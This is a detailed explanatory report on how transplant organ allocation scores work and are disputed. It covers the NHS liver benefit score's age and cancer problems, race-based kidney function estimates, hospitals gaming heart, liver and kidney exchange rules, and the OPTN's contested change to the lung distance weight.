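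TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Younger patients already waited longer before the score was introduced in 2018, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, but the gap has since grown. NHSBT told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives (quoted in Super Punch, 2024).

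Attia and colleagues give evidence for both sides. They note that after 2018 livers moved from younger to older patients and death rates evened out across ages, which implies that older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting. A policy that equalises the risk of death is arguably fair. But the two age groups in their study were equally ill by the standard measures. Both had a median of 56 on UKELD, a British score for the severity of liver disease based on blood tests. An older patient could get a TBS high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients would have needed more than 60.

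Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether the waiting list model is right that a 65-year-old would die much sooner than a 30-year-old with the same blood results. Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting list data might have made the predictions inaccurate, but they compared the model's outputs without testing them against what happened to patients.

Those affected had trouble finding this out. Narayanan and colleagues retell the *Financial Times*' account of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that the score existed. When she asked health officials how it worked, they repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually learned how age affected it from a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of Attia's co-authors. Her doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal.

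### The mistake about cancer

The score also wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) brought the problem to wider attention. Narayanan and colleagues think it went unnoticed because cancer patients had a separate model. Each model could look plausible by itself, and the error became visible only when someone put the same patient through both.

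NHSBT's own monitoring committee had already raised concerns about how few offers cancer patients were getting, and a new working unit began to investigate after a meeting in November 2019. The unit traced much of the problem to the reference patient's survival curve. Hardly anyone stays on the list for more than two years, so there was little data for years three to five. The curve also depended on the year the reference patient joined the list, and the original score treated every new candidate as if they had joined in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer.

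The unit tried 14 versions of the score on 1,194 registrations from 2018 and 2019, when cancer patients made up 21% of the list and received 12% of the transplants. These are four of the results in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the companion paper:

| Version of the score | Deaths and removals | Livers offered first to a cancer patient | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
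| As introduced in 2018 | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Newer data, earliest reference year | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| Newer data, latest reference year | 45 | 21% | 3,740 |
| Recommended | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The second and third versions differ only in the reference year. Changing this seemingly technical setting raised cancer patients' share of first offers from 3% to 21%.

The unit could not use the data to choose between the versions, because the data ended after two years, so it considered who would get the livers. It rejected versions that put cancer patients first for less than 10% of donors. It also rejected versions that gave them a larger share of livers than their share of the list, including the one with the fewest deaths (42). For the recommended version, it took the reference curves from published studies. The unit estimated that this version would produce 200 fewer patient-years than the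 existing score. In correcting a prediction, the unit was also deciding what share of livers cancer patients ought to have.

That decision is also open to dispute. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which used American data, found that patients with the most common liver cancer benefited from a transplant but that other patients were likely to gain more. Giving cancer patients a smaller share of livers than their share of the waiting list might therefore be right if benefit is the only aim.

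The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022. They probably widened the age gap, because cancer patients tend to be older. People in their sixties made up 32% of the list and received 37% of the livers in reality, but 43% in the simulation of the recommended version. In another correction in May 2023, NHSBT kept the five-year horizon but stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, even though that factor had been statistically significant.

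### What patients asked for in the review

NHSBT began a full review of the scheme in about 2024, and in 2025 it asked patients and the public what the scheme should aim for. Before people answered, the British Liver Trust, a charity that helped with the survey, explained the aims of need, utility and benefit and gave arguments for and against each. The experts had compared the same three aims in 2014. NHSBT's medical director and senior managers would still make the final decision.

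In a joint reply, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked NHSBT to consider life years beyond the five-year cap, publish the calculation in a form patients could follow, and take account of quality of life. One patient, who was 39 at transplant, had waited more than three years and described the time as existing, not living. Predicted survival can't measure this kind of harm, however long the time horizon, because it counts a year spent too exhausted to work the same as a year in good health.

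PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in young adults. *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to the review's draft report, welcomed proposals for a simpler score based on need, a way to appeal, and a tool for patients to look up their own priority. The draft also recommended that age should not enter the new score as an "unadjusted variable". PSC Support was angry that NHSBT had left some agreed changes unimplemented for more than five years.

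A score based on need would end the argument about the horizon because it would not count years gained. Mina's later decades would still be ignored, but she would no longer lose to an equally ill patient because of her age, provided that age was left out of the calculation. To leave it out, the designers might have to ignore something that helps to predict death. In US kidney allocation, by contrast, older patients objected to a rule that counted life years.

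By the end of 2025, Manas (2025) had told transplant staff in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was finished. He named Ian Rowe, a co-author of both of Attia's papers, as one of the two people who would lead the implementation. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's web page for clinicians, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still presented the TBS as the way livers are matched, and no replacement is known to have started by early December. NHSBT did announce that month that children would get higher priority for adult hearts, after pressure from doctors and families that The News International reported in *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

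### The race term in kidney function estimates

If every prediction in the liver score were perfect, the score would no longer overestimate cancer patients' survival and give them too little priority as a result. Mina would still rank below Noel because the score leaves out her later years, and anyone who thinks those years should count would still consider it the wrong measure. American kidney allocation had a problem that better predictions could fix, and the OPTN dealt with it very differently.

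Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, together with age and sex. For years the standard American equations also multiplied the result by a fixed number if the patient was Black, 1.212 in one widely used equation and 1.159 in its 2009 successor. They did this because Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level.

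The multiplier mattered because adults can start to build up waiting time for a kidney only when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, or when they begin dialysis. For a 50-year-old white man with a creatinine level of 3.8 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gave an estimate of 17.4, low enough for his waiting time to start. For a Black man of the same age and creatinine level, the equation multiplied that estimate by 1.159 to give 20.2, so he could not start building up waiting time unless he was on dialysis.

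A Black patient's unmultiplied estimate had to fall to 17.3, or to 16.5 with the older equation, for the multiplied estimate to reach 20. This delayed someone losing two points of function a year by about 16 or 21 months, unless dialysis came first. The patient stayed behind others because of the lost time for as long as they were all on the list.

Unlike the value of a year of life, kidney function can be measured directly, so the equations can be checked. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, found that the 2009 equation overestimated Black participants' function by a median of 3.7 points and other participants' by 0.5. With the multiplier deleted, it underestimated Black participants' function by 7.1. A new equation without race underestimated their function by 3.6 and overestimated everyone else's by 3.9.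 Most participants had much healthier kidneys than transplant candidates do, so the errors would be smaller at function levels near 20. None of the versions was accurate for both groups, so choosing one meant deciding how to divide the error between them.

The OPTN banned race-based estimates in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to search their records for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier, and to apply to restore the lost time. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 candidates had been credited with extra waiting time, two years on average. Two extra years can move a candidate a long way up a match run. The number of additional transplants is harder to establish, because some of these candidates would have received a kidney anyway and each one who rose in the ranking moved ahead of somebody else.

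The OPTN could restore the waiting time because it could use old blood tests to work out the date each person should have qualified. NHSBT has no such date for the young patients who waited behind older ones. To determine which of them should have had a liver, and when, it would first have to decide how many years of survival the score should have counted.

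## How hospitals, doctors and patients respond to allocation rules

Every allocation score depends on facts that hospitals report, and the hospitals know how the score uses them. A hospital that wants an organ for its own patient can choose the treatment that earns more priority, misreport a test result, or keep its easiest-to-match patients out of a shared pool. The organisations that place the organs can also depart from the ranking. Goodhart's law describes the general problem that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target.

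Only some of these responses are fraud. A doctor who chooses the treatment that gives a patient higher priority may also think it is the better treatment, so a change in behaviour after a rule change rarely has only one explanation.

### Heart devices and the 2018 rules

In October 2018 the OPTN replaced three priority levels for heart transplant candidates with six statuses, which depend largely on the treatment a patient is getting. Patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device in the aorta that inflates and deflates to help the heart, qualified for status 2. Patients with a durable left ventricular assist device (LVAD), an implanted pump that can support someone for years, dropped to status 4.

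This gave doctors a reason to choose a balloon pump for patients who might have managed without one. The share of patients supported by a balloon pump until their transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%, according to figures cited by Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*. The pump can reduce blood flow to the abdominal organs and, with longer use, cause bleeding, so some patients may have taken on medical risks to move up the list. Many doctors have since switched to a newer temporary pump, but they have the same incentive to use it.

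Anagnostides and colleagues call this kind of manipulation rampant, but the increase alone doesn't prove that. Because patients with LVADs now had lower priority, doctors may have implanted fewer of the devices and needed another way to keep patients alive. Hospitals may also have started listing very sick patients who previously had little hope of getting a heart in time. The rules also seem to have achieved much of their purpose. *Association of the 2018 U.S. Heart Allocation Policy Change* (2025) estimates that transplants saved 5,904 life-years in the first three years after the change, compared with 4,259 before, although part of the gain came from a higher transplant rate.

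A better test is whether having the device still identifies the patients closest to death. Zhang, Narang and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Risk Score Predicting Death Without Transplant*, built the US candidate risk score (US-CRS), which relies mainly on blood tests. It also counts LVADs and the most powerful kinds of short-term support, but not balloon pumps. When the researchers added balloon pumps to the short-term support category, the category's effect on predicted risk fell by 54%. Some of this drop is expected because a balloon pump does less than the other machines and suits less severe cases. But it means a rule based on balloon pumps gives high priority to many patients who are not especially likely to die soon. Given one candidate who died and one who didn't, the US-CRS gave the higher risk to the one who died about 79% of the time, compared with about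 68% for the six statuses.

Waiting time also gives hospitals a reason to list patients earlier than necessary, because candidates who have waited longer come first within a status. Among the most urgent heart candidates from 2010 to 2024, nearly 14% of deaths came within a week of listing, too soon for waiting time to help.

### Exceptions for patients who don't qualify

A doctor whose patient doesn't meet the criteria for a heart status can ask for an exception by arguing that the patient's need is as urgent as that of others in that status. One aim of the 2018 rules was to make exceptions less common, but 38.6% of candidates used them between October 2018 and September 2024.

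*Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* (Fatma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared these candidates with those who had met the standard criteria. The US-CRS goes up to 50, and a score of 40 or more is in roughly the top fifth of predicted risk in the group used to build it.

| Status and how candidates reached it | Candidates | Median US-CRS | Share below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status 1, standard criteria | 163 | 50 | 1.8% |
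| Status 1, exception | 178 | 45 | 33.1% |
| Status 2, standard criteria | 687 | 46 | 19.2% |
| Status 2, exception | 1,115 | 42 | 41.3% |

More than half of the candidates in each status were there by exception, and many of them had fairly low predicted risk. The gap in predicted risk in status 1 is partly built into the score, which counts as a sign of risk being on ECMO, a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs. Of the candidates who met the standard criteria, 72% were on ECMO, compared with 5% of those with exceptions. But an earlier study that Fatma and colleagues cite found that exception candidates' actual risk of dying on the waiting list was also lower than that of other candidates, by 51% in status 1 and 61% in status 2.

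Doctors may have had other good reasons for requesting exceptions. Candidates with type O blood, very large bodies or high sensitisation have trouble finding a suitable heart even if they aren't about to die, and the statuses do little for them. Some patients need a short-term device but can't have one for medical reasons. In statuses 3 and 4, exception candidates generally had higher predicted risk than the rest, so those exceptions corrected mistakes in the rule. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who use devices may likewise be compensating for a status that doesn't reflect how ill the patient is.

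Requests for urgency exceptions mix several claims. A hospital that thinks the rules are unfair to its type O patients has to say that they are close to death, because the request must be based on urgency. Fatma and colleagues suggest giving patients separate points for disadvantages such as blood type in a future heart score, so that doctors could make the argument openly.

### The German liver cases

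Putting a patient on a balloon pump changes the treatment, but the hospital still reports it truthfully. In Germany, some hospitals reported treatment that never happened. Germany had ranked most liver candidates since December 2006 by the MELD score, which predicts death from three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

The MELD score combines bilirubin (which reflects liver function), INR (which measures how slowly the blood clots) and creatinine (which reflects kidney function). Dialysis lowers creatinine without curing the kidneys, so anyone who has had dialysis twice in the past week is given the maximum creatinine value, 4.0. A hypothetical patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 has a MELD score of 15. Falsely reporting two dialysis sessions in the past week would raise that score to 28 without changing any blood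 test results.

In 2012 investigators found that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen had reported dialysis that patients had not received. Hospitals in Regensburg, Munich and Leipzig also had irregularities, and some of the cases involved manipulated blood samples. The hospitals gained transplants, and their patients went ahead of sicker people elsewhere.

Doctors who reported dialysis that never took place must have known the reports were false, although they may well have believed they were saving their own patients. A court acquitted the Göttingen surgeon at the centre of the scandal in 2015, and Germany's highest criminal court upheld the acquittal in 2017. Falsifying the data was not a specific crime at the time, and the courts did not find that he had intended to kill the patients who were passed over.

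The number of deceased donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. It had already fallen by about a hundred the year before the scandal, so the scandal may not explain the whole decline. But if even half the decline came from lost trust, the manipulation deprived far more patients of a transplant than it helped.

### Keeping easy pairs out of the kidney exchange

Hospitals can also gain by leaving patients out of a shared system. Suppose a hospital called Northside has two patients, Omar and Priya, whose donors can swap. Omar's pair could also join a three-way exchange with Quinn and Rosa, patients at other hospitals who have no other match.

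| What Northside does | Who gets a kidney | Northside's patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers both pairs nationally | Omar, Quinn, Rosa | 1 | 3 |
| Arranges its own swap | Omar, Priya | 2 | 2 |

An exchange that maximises transplants chooses the three-way swap, so Northside does better if it doesn't report Omar and Priya. If every hospital does this, the national pool fills up with patients like Quinn and Rosa, who are hard to match partly because the easy-to-match pairs are missing.

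No rule for a single matching run can solve this. If the exchange promised Northside that both its patients would get kidneys, Quinn and Rosa would go without. Economists have proved more generally that an exchange can't always both maximize transplants and give every hospital a reason to register all its pairs.

*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) found that individual hospitals, not national exchanges, arranged most kidney exchange transplants in the United States. It estimated that fixing this problem could increase kidney exchange transplants by 30% to 63%. The estimate comes from a model of how many transplants a pool of a given size and mix can produce, so it is less certain than a count of missed matches would be. Hospitals also have legitimate reasons to match their own pairs. An internal swap is quicker to organise and doesn't require flying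 a kidney across the country or relying on another hospital's tests.

Agarwal and colleagues blame both the way exchanges reward hospitals and the costs that hospitals bear. An exchange normally rewards a hospital only by finding kidneys for its own patients, however much its pairs help patients elsewhere. They propose giving hospitals points based on how many extra transplants each pair makes possible. In the example, the exchange can arrange three transplants with Omar's pair and none without it, while Priya's pair adds nothing. Northside would earn points for registering Omar and could use them to get Priya a kidney in a later run. This works only if Northside trusts that the later run will find Priya a kidney, and she has to wait for it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that points would not be enough unless hospitals were also paid differently or the government required them to take part.

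A similar conflict can arise with deceased donors. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026) modelled a single national list, using rough figures from US kidney transplantation in 2023. The list gave patients in every region the same chance of a transplant, but four regions did worse than if they had kept their own organs. Another policy produced just as many transplants without making any region worse off, but patients' chances differed by region. Those four regions would have a reason to resist a list that many people would call fairer.

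### Hospitals that protect their ratings

The SRTR, the contractor that analyses US transplant data, publishes ratings of transplant hospitals based partly on how many patients die on the waiting list and how many transplanted organs survive a year. A hospital with a poor rating can lose insurance contracts. The SRTR adjusts the ratings for how ill the patients are, but if the adjustment is insufficient, a hospital can improve its rating by turning down risky organs and risky patients.

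About 20% of the adult heart candidates listed from 2010 to 2024 left the list without getting a transplant or dying. Hospitals recorded more than a third of these as too sick for a transplant and nearly a third as "other". Removing a dying patient keeps the death out of the hospital's figures, but some patients do become too ill for surgery, and the records don't show whether a patient was removed for that reason or to protect the figures. Hospitals can also decline to list a patient, which isn't recorded in the national data.

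Anagnostides and colleagues looked for signs that surgeons put off risky heart transplants until a new reporting period begins. One of the two annual periods closes in April, and they found that heart transplants and acceptance rates rose in May. The effect was small, and they say that ruling out other causes would take a more careful analysis.

### Why organs go out of sequence

If dozens of hospitals refuse a kidney in turn, it deteriorates while the procurement organisation works down the match run. Policy lets the organisation depart from the order when it believes delay would waste the organ. It may then tell several hospitals at once that the organ is available, or go straight to a hospital it expects to accept. Each organisation judges for itself when to do this.

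Procurement organisations used to place about 1% of organs out of waiting-list order. For kidneys, the share rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023, and for all organs it reached about 19% that year. Anagnostides and colleagues link the growth to federal rules under which each procurement organisation has been monitored for wasted organs since 2021. Calling a hospital that is willing to take the organ improves the organisation's figures and saves its staff hours of work. The hospitals also benefit, particularly those on good terms with the staff. The patients who receive these organs tend to be better off, and the candidates they overtake usually cannot find out that they were passed over.

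If nobody higher on the list would have accepted the organ, going out of sequence harms no one and saves a transplant. The number of discarded organs rose over the same period, which Anagnostides and colleagues take as a reason to doubt that going out of sequence was necessary. The rise is weak evidence, because organisations under pressure to produce more transplants may recover more organs of doubtful quality.

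Out-of-sequence allocation of lungs became more common after the composite allocation score took effect in 2023. An HRSA representative told the OPTN's lung committee that it had grown most where travel distances and logistical problems had increased, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2025). The representative also cited *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which found that these lungs tended to travel farther than lungs placed in order. That is surprising if the aim is to save time, but nearby hospitals may have already refused the lungs. A member of a procurement organisation suggested another reason, which is that lungs travel farther when a machine keeps them alive outside the body.

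The same member said their organisation had placed only five lungs out of sequence that year. In four cases the donor's family or hospital had set a time limit that ran out, and in the fifth a hospital had backed out late. HRSA replied that the problem was smaller in that part of the country. The national data on why organs are placed out of sequence are poor, so nobody could say how typical the five cases were.

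Going out of sequence also works against one of the values in the score. When procurement organisations followed the match run, 87% of type O donors' lungs went to type O recipients, compared with 78% when the organisations went out of sequence. If a fifth of these lungs were allocated out of sequence, about 85% overall would go to type O recipients, so ending the practice would raise that share by two percentage points at most.

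### Patients who register twice

A US patient may register at several hospitals. In the heart data, 2.16% of candidates did so, and 80% of them got a transplant, compared with 73% of other candidates. Their hospitals were 379 nautical miles apart on average, and candidates whose hospitals were farther apart did better. Patients need money for a second evaluation and to reach a distant hospital within hours, sometimes by private plane.

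Patients who registered at a second hospital had lower mortality on the waiting list, despite often having a more urgent status. The second registration may have helped them, but they would probably have done better than average anyway, because a patient has to be well enough to travel and live long enough to register again. A ban on second registrations would hurt some people who aren't rich, since a second hospital may be the only realistic chance of an organ for a patient who is hard to match.

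### Israel's priority for registered donors

Some allocation rules are designed to change behaviour. Israel passed a law in 2008 that gives priority for organs to people who have agreed to donate their own. Adults who have held a donor card for at least three years get some priority, and people whose close relatives hold cards get less. The highest priority goes to people who have donated an organ to a stranger or whose close relative became a donor after death. The three-year delay stops people from signing up only when they fall ill.

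Registrations rose around the time the priority took effect in 2012, especially before a deadline after which new cardholders had to wait the three years. Signing a card doesn't guarantee a donation, because doctors in Israel still ask the family. *Incentivizing Authorization for Deceased Organ Donation with Organ Allocation Priority* (Stoler, Kessler and colleagues, 2016) found that the share of families who agreed rose from about 45% before the reform to about 55% in its first five years. The whole increase can't be attributed to the priority, because the reform also included a publicity campaign and better compensation for living donors.

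The card contained a loophole. A person could tick a box that made donation conditional on a clergyman's approval at the time of death and still get full priority. Someone who never intended to donate could therefore sign, tick the box and move up the list. Some people who ticked it presumably had a sincere religious concern, but nothing on the card distinguished them from those who never intended to donate.

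*Loopholes Undermine Donation* (Kessler and Roth, 2014) used a laboratory game to test the effect of a loophole that let players claim donor priority without donating. Priority for donors increased donations when only real donors could get it. When the loophole was available, most players used it, and the increase disappeared. When players could also see how many others were using it, donations fell below the level with no priority rule. Players were risking small sums of money rather than their organs, but the result suggests that a visible loophole can discourage people who would otherwise have donated.

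### Strategic answers to surveys

The people who help set the weights can also have a stake in the result. Suppose ten people each state how much weight distance should have, and the rule uses the average. Nine of them say 10%, and the tenth wants 20%. An honest answer from the tenth brings the average to 11%, but an answer of 100% brings it to 19%, close to what that person wants. Other voting rules have the same problem. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, when a vote can have three or more outcomes, any rule other than letting one person decide will sometimes reward a voter for misstating their preferences.

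Anagnostides and colleagues apply this to the analytic hierarchy process used for US lungs. They expect staff from small rural hospitals to favour wide sharing of organs, and staff from large urban ones to oppose it. But in the lung committee's discussions, members from smaller hospitals were among those worried about giving distance less weight, so self-interest may be harder to predict than the paper assumes. Anagnostides and colleagues also cite a recent heart survey in which prior living donors received 13.9% of the weight, although favouring them does not help the most medically urgent patients. Gratitude explains that result at least as well as strategic answering does.

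The lung committee treated the answers as advice and adjusted the weights afterwards, which limited what anyone could gain by exaggerating. But this also left the final decision to committee members, who had interests of their own.

### Which safeguards worked

Review boards have been the main check on requests for heart exceptions, but they have stopped few of them. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) covers 32,714 requests made for 11,508 patients between October 2018 and May 2025. Boards approved 96.9% of the requests. Patients get the higher status as soon as the hospital applies, but the median request took three days to reach the board, and 26.1% of patients had a new heart before the board received their application.

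They included 174 patients whose requests the board later denied. Half of the 86 who had been in status 2 would otherwise have been in status 4. Ahn and colleagues had full match runs for 163 of the hearts and counted 11,374 candidates whom the recipients had overtaken. That number overstates the harm, because each heart could have gone to only one of those candidates.

Ahn and colleagues want boards to decide before the patient moves up. This would have prevented many of the 174 transplants, but it would delay upgrades for the large majority of patients, whose requests the boards approve. Even with immediate upgrades, 124 patients died or became too sick while their applications were on the way to the boards. Getting requests to the boards within hours would reduce both problems.

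Clearer criteria haven't reduced the number of exceptions. The OPTN issued guidance and a template for status 2 exception requests in 2020, yet hospitals then used exceptions more often. OPTN's *Guidance and Policy Addressing Adult Heart Allocation* asked commenters what they inferred about the statuses themselves from the volume of such requests. OPTN's *Amend Status Extension Requirements in Adult Heart Allocation Policy* proposed stricter conditions for keeping a status after the first qualifying period. Such conditions can shorten the time a device keeps a patient at a higher status, but they don't remove the initial incentive to use the device. A single national board has reviewed exceptions for children's hearts since 2021. Daniel Ahn told Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) that it had failed to bring priority closer to the risk of death because it kept the same three broad statuses.

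Basing priority on blood tests instead of treatments addresses the cause of manipulation more directly. A doctor can defend a balloon pump as a matter of judgement, but to change a blood test result someone has to lie or tamper with a sample. Lyden, White and Parker, in *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*, report that in March 2024 the OPTN's heart committee heard a proposal to use the US-CRS. The six statuses were still in use in October 2026, so nobody has seen how hospitals would respond to the score. Manipulation may still be possible, because the score counts some devices and German hospitals have falsified a score based on blood tests.

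Germany responded to its scandal with regular audits of every transplant programme, a rule that several doctors must jointly confirm a patient's data, and a 2013 law that made false reporting a crime. Later audits found much less falsification of liver data. All three measures arrived at about the same time and under press scrutiny, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

Anagnostides and colleagues propose random audits for American heart programmes. An audit deters a hospital if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what the hospital gains. If auditors check one case in twenty and always recognise abuse, the penalty must exceed twenty times the gain. Auditors can easily recognise invented dialysis because they only need to establish whether the treatment took place. Proving that a patient didn't need a balloon pump would be much harder, so audits are likely to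 work better against false reports than against questionable treatment.

Federal scrutiny of out-of-sequence allocation had the quickest measured effect. It began in 2025, and the share of organs placed out of sequence fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. Procurement organisations evidently had more choice about this than some had suggested, although these figures don't measure how many organs were wasted because the organisations kept to the list for too long.

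The OPTN has also tried to give organ procurement organisations a legitimate way to place organs quickly. OPTN's *Board of Directors Meeting Summary* (2025) records a vote of 29 to 2 to extend a trial of expedited placement until the end of 2026. Under the trial, an organisation must follow an approved and published protocol that sets out which organs qualify, which candidates may receive them and when expedited placement may begin. Staff can still skip most of the list, but they can no longer decide for themselves which patient to offer an organ to after it has been recovered.

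## Who may change the weights: disputes over US lung allocation

In November 2025 the OPTN's board also tried to reduce out-of-sequence allocation by voting to raise the lung score's weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15%. The 10% figure had come from participants in the 2020 exercise. The board acted under emergency powers, before consulting the public and against the advice of its lung committee. The dispute that followed was as much about who may change a weight, and how, as about what the weight should be.

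Lung patients had twice before forced a change in the rules within days, both times by going to court.

### Two lawsuits

In 2013 Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was waiting for a lung transplant in Philadelphia. Few children's lungs became available, and a child under 12 could get an adult's lungs only after adolescents and adults in the area had turned them down, no matter how ill the child was. Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, declined to set the rule aside. Sarah's parents sued, and on 5 June a federal judge ordered Sebelius to stop applying the rule to Sarah. Sarah received adult lungs a week later and, when those failed, a second pair within days.

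The rule was hard to defend, since it could put a gravely ill child behind a much healthier adult. But the judge heard from only one family, and whoever would otherwise have received those lungs had no lawyer in court. On 10 June the OPTN's executive committee let any hospital ask a review board to treat a child under 12 as an adolescent, so other children could benefit without suing.

Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old patient in Manhattan, sued the Department of Health and Human Services in November 2017. Lungs donated across the river in New Jersey went first to candidates in that local area, even if they were less ill than she was. Within a week, the executive committee replaced the local areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital, and invited public comment afterwards. Holman's complaint had a legal basis, because the Final Rule already limited how much a patient's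 location could count.

Courts can act quickly for a patient who is about to die, and they can rule that a boundary breaks a regulation. But they are badly placed to set weights, because no regulation specifies whether distance should make up 10% or 15% of a score.

### HRSA's case for a change

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* reports that in October 2025 HRSA presented preliminary analyses linking the rise in out-of-sequence lung allocation to the score introduced in 2023. The proposed explanation was that the score brings candidates from many different hospitals to the top of the match run, so procurement staff have more hospitals to deal with and are more tempted to abandon the order.

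HRSA had some data to support this. The median number of hospitals represented among the first 25 candidates had risen from about 8 to 15 after the new score took effect. The median was also higher in match runs where staff had departed from the order. A comparison of regions was more persuasive. Compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation a lot, and not in the West, where it had changed allocation little.

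HRSA's representatives also argued on principle that allocation should be orderly rather than arbitrary. They said that out-of-sequence allocation had affected about 90% of the people on the waiting list, and that money the OPTN was spending on lawsuits should have gone to patients. The argument is serious because a carefully chosen weight on urgency doesn't help a patient whom staff skip.

Members of the lung committee doubted the explanation. Staff mostly departed from the ranked order early in the match run, before they had contacted many hospitals. HRSA suggested that this had become a learned behaviour. A committee member from a procurement organisation blamed time limits and late refusals. The member told the OPTN that working through the first 20 candidates could take more than 11 hours, because each adds another 30-minute wait. Moving the hospitals closer together would not shorten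 those waits.

By November, out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had also fallen close to its level before the 2023 score took effect, although nobody had changed the score. HRSA's opponents took the drop as proof that its change was unnecessary. Thomas Kaleekal, a lung transplant physician at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, disagreed in a comment to the OPTN. He argued that a practice which stops as soon as regulators look at it was probably favouring some hospitals all along, and called for a structural remedy. His suspicion may be right, but it is a better reason to keep overseeing procurement staff than to change the weight on distance.

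### What the committee modelled and how it voted

The board gave the committee its task on 16 October. Two weeks later, members saw simulations that kept the existing distance scales and varied the weight on efficiency from 0% to 100%. A higher weight shortened journeys, but it was likely to increase deaths on the waiting list and worsen access for type O candidates. The committee said it would oppose any change expected to increase waiting-list deaths.

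It preferred to speed up measures that the board had already approved, such as filters that remove candidates who couldn't accept a particular donor's lungs. Some of these still needed approval from the federal budget office. Members also wanted the OPTN's compliance committee to deal with the small number of procurement organisations responsible for most of the cases. Several suggested sending offers to hospitals in batches. None of these measures would have required reconsidering how much distance should matter.

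The board nevertheless asked for a policy proposal in time for its meeting on 20 November, as OPTN (2025) records. On 17 November the committee considered three options alongside leaving the score alone:

| Option | Weight on efficiency | How the points fall with distance | Median number of hospitals among the first 25 candidates | Simulated deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | Existing scales | 16 | – |
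| Scale 1 | 18% | To half between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 14 | Stable |
| Scale 2 | 15% | To a quarter between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 14 | Slight rise, within the confidence intervals |
| Scale 3 | 10% | Full points up to 100 nautical miles, then as in scale 2 | 15 | Beginning to rise |

Each new scale cut the median travel distance by about 100 nautical miles and barely changed the transplant rate for type O candidates. Children and very short candidates did slightly worse, though the decline for children was smallest under scale 2.

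The simulated benefit was small, since going from 16 hospitals to 14 would reverse only a fraction of the rise from 8 to 15 that HRSA had described. The simulated harm was also small, but a rise within the confidence intervals may still be real. A representative of the SRTR warned that counting deaths could miss other damage, because patients who wait longer may survive to transplant in much worse condition. Short candidates, who are often women, already had less access to transplants, and she or a colleague pointed out that the disadvantages of being short and having type O blood compound each other.

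The committee then voted twice, according to the OPTN. Twelve members recommended no change until they had monitored the trend, and nobody voted for another option. The vice chair then asked which of the three scales members would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose scale 2 with a weight of 15%, none chose another scale, and three abstained.

Both sides later described these votes selectively. The board's summary describes the first vote only as unanimous "discomfort" with changing the system, then gives the 9–0 result with three abstentions. Patient groups refer to unanimous opposition, which is accurate for the first vote but omits the second. Kaleekal attended the meeting as a committee member and six months later wrote in strong support of the change. The OPTN didn't publish individual votes, so it is unclear whether he changed his mind, abstained or left before the vote.

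If members had refused to choose in the second vote, the board might have adopted a worse option, such as the one under which simulated deaths began to rise even with no extra weight. But by choosing, they gave the board an expert recommendation to cite for a change they had just advised against.

### An emergency that took five months

On 20 November the board approved the increase by 30 votes to 2. Its members discussed whether the recent improvement would last once regulators stopped monitoring it, and what the decision would mean for restarting work on continuous distribution for other organs. In the resolution, reproduced in OPTN (2025), the board declared that emergency action was warranted, raised the weight to 15%, reduced the other weights in proportion, and required a public consultation within six months of the change taking effect. The change would lapse after 12 months unless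 the board adopted, amended or replaced it.

The wording covered every allocation policy with a placement efficiency weight, although only lung allocation used a continuous distribution score. It did not describe the new distance scale, which took effect along with the weight. The summaries of the two November votes also do not mention the 2020 exercise. Patients and professionals had helped to set the weight that the board was changing, but apparently nobody asked them whether they would agree to the change.

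In February 2026 the OPTN's contractor had not yet added the change to the matching system. OPTN (2026) describes the change as a response to an HRSA directive on allocation inequities. That seems somewhat at odds with an HRSA representative's statement to the committee in October that the problem needed attention soon but the agency would not dictate which policy to make.

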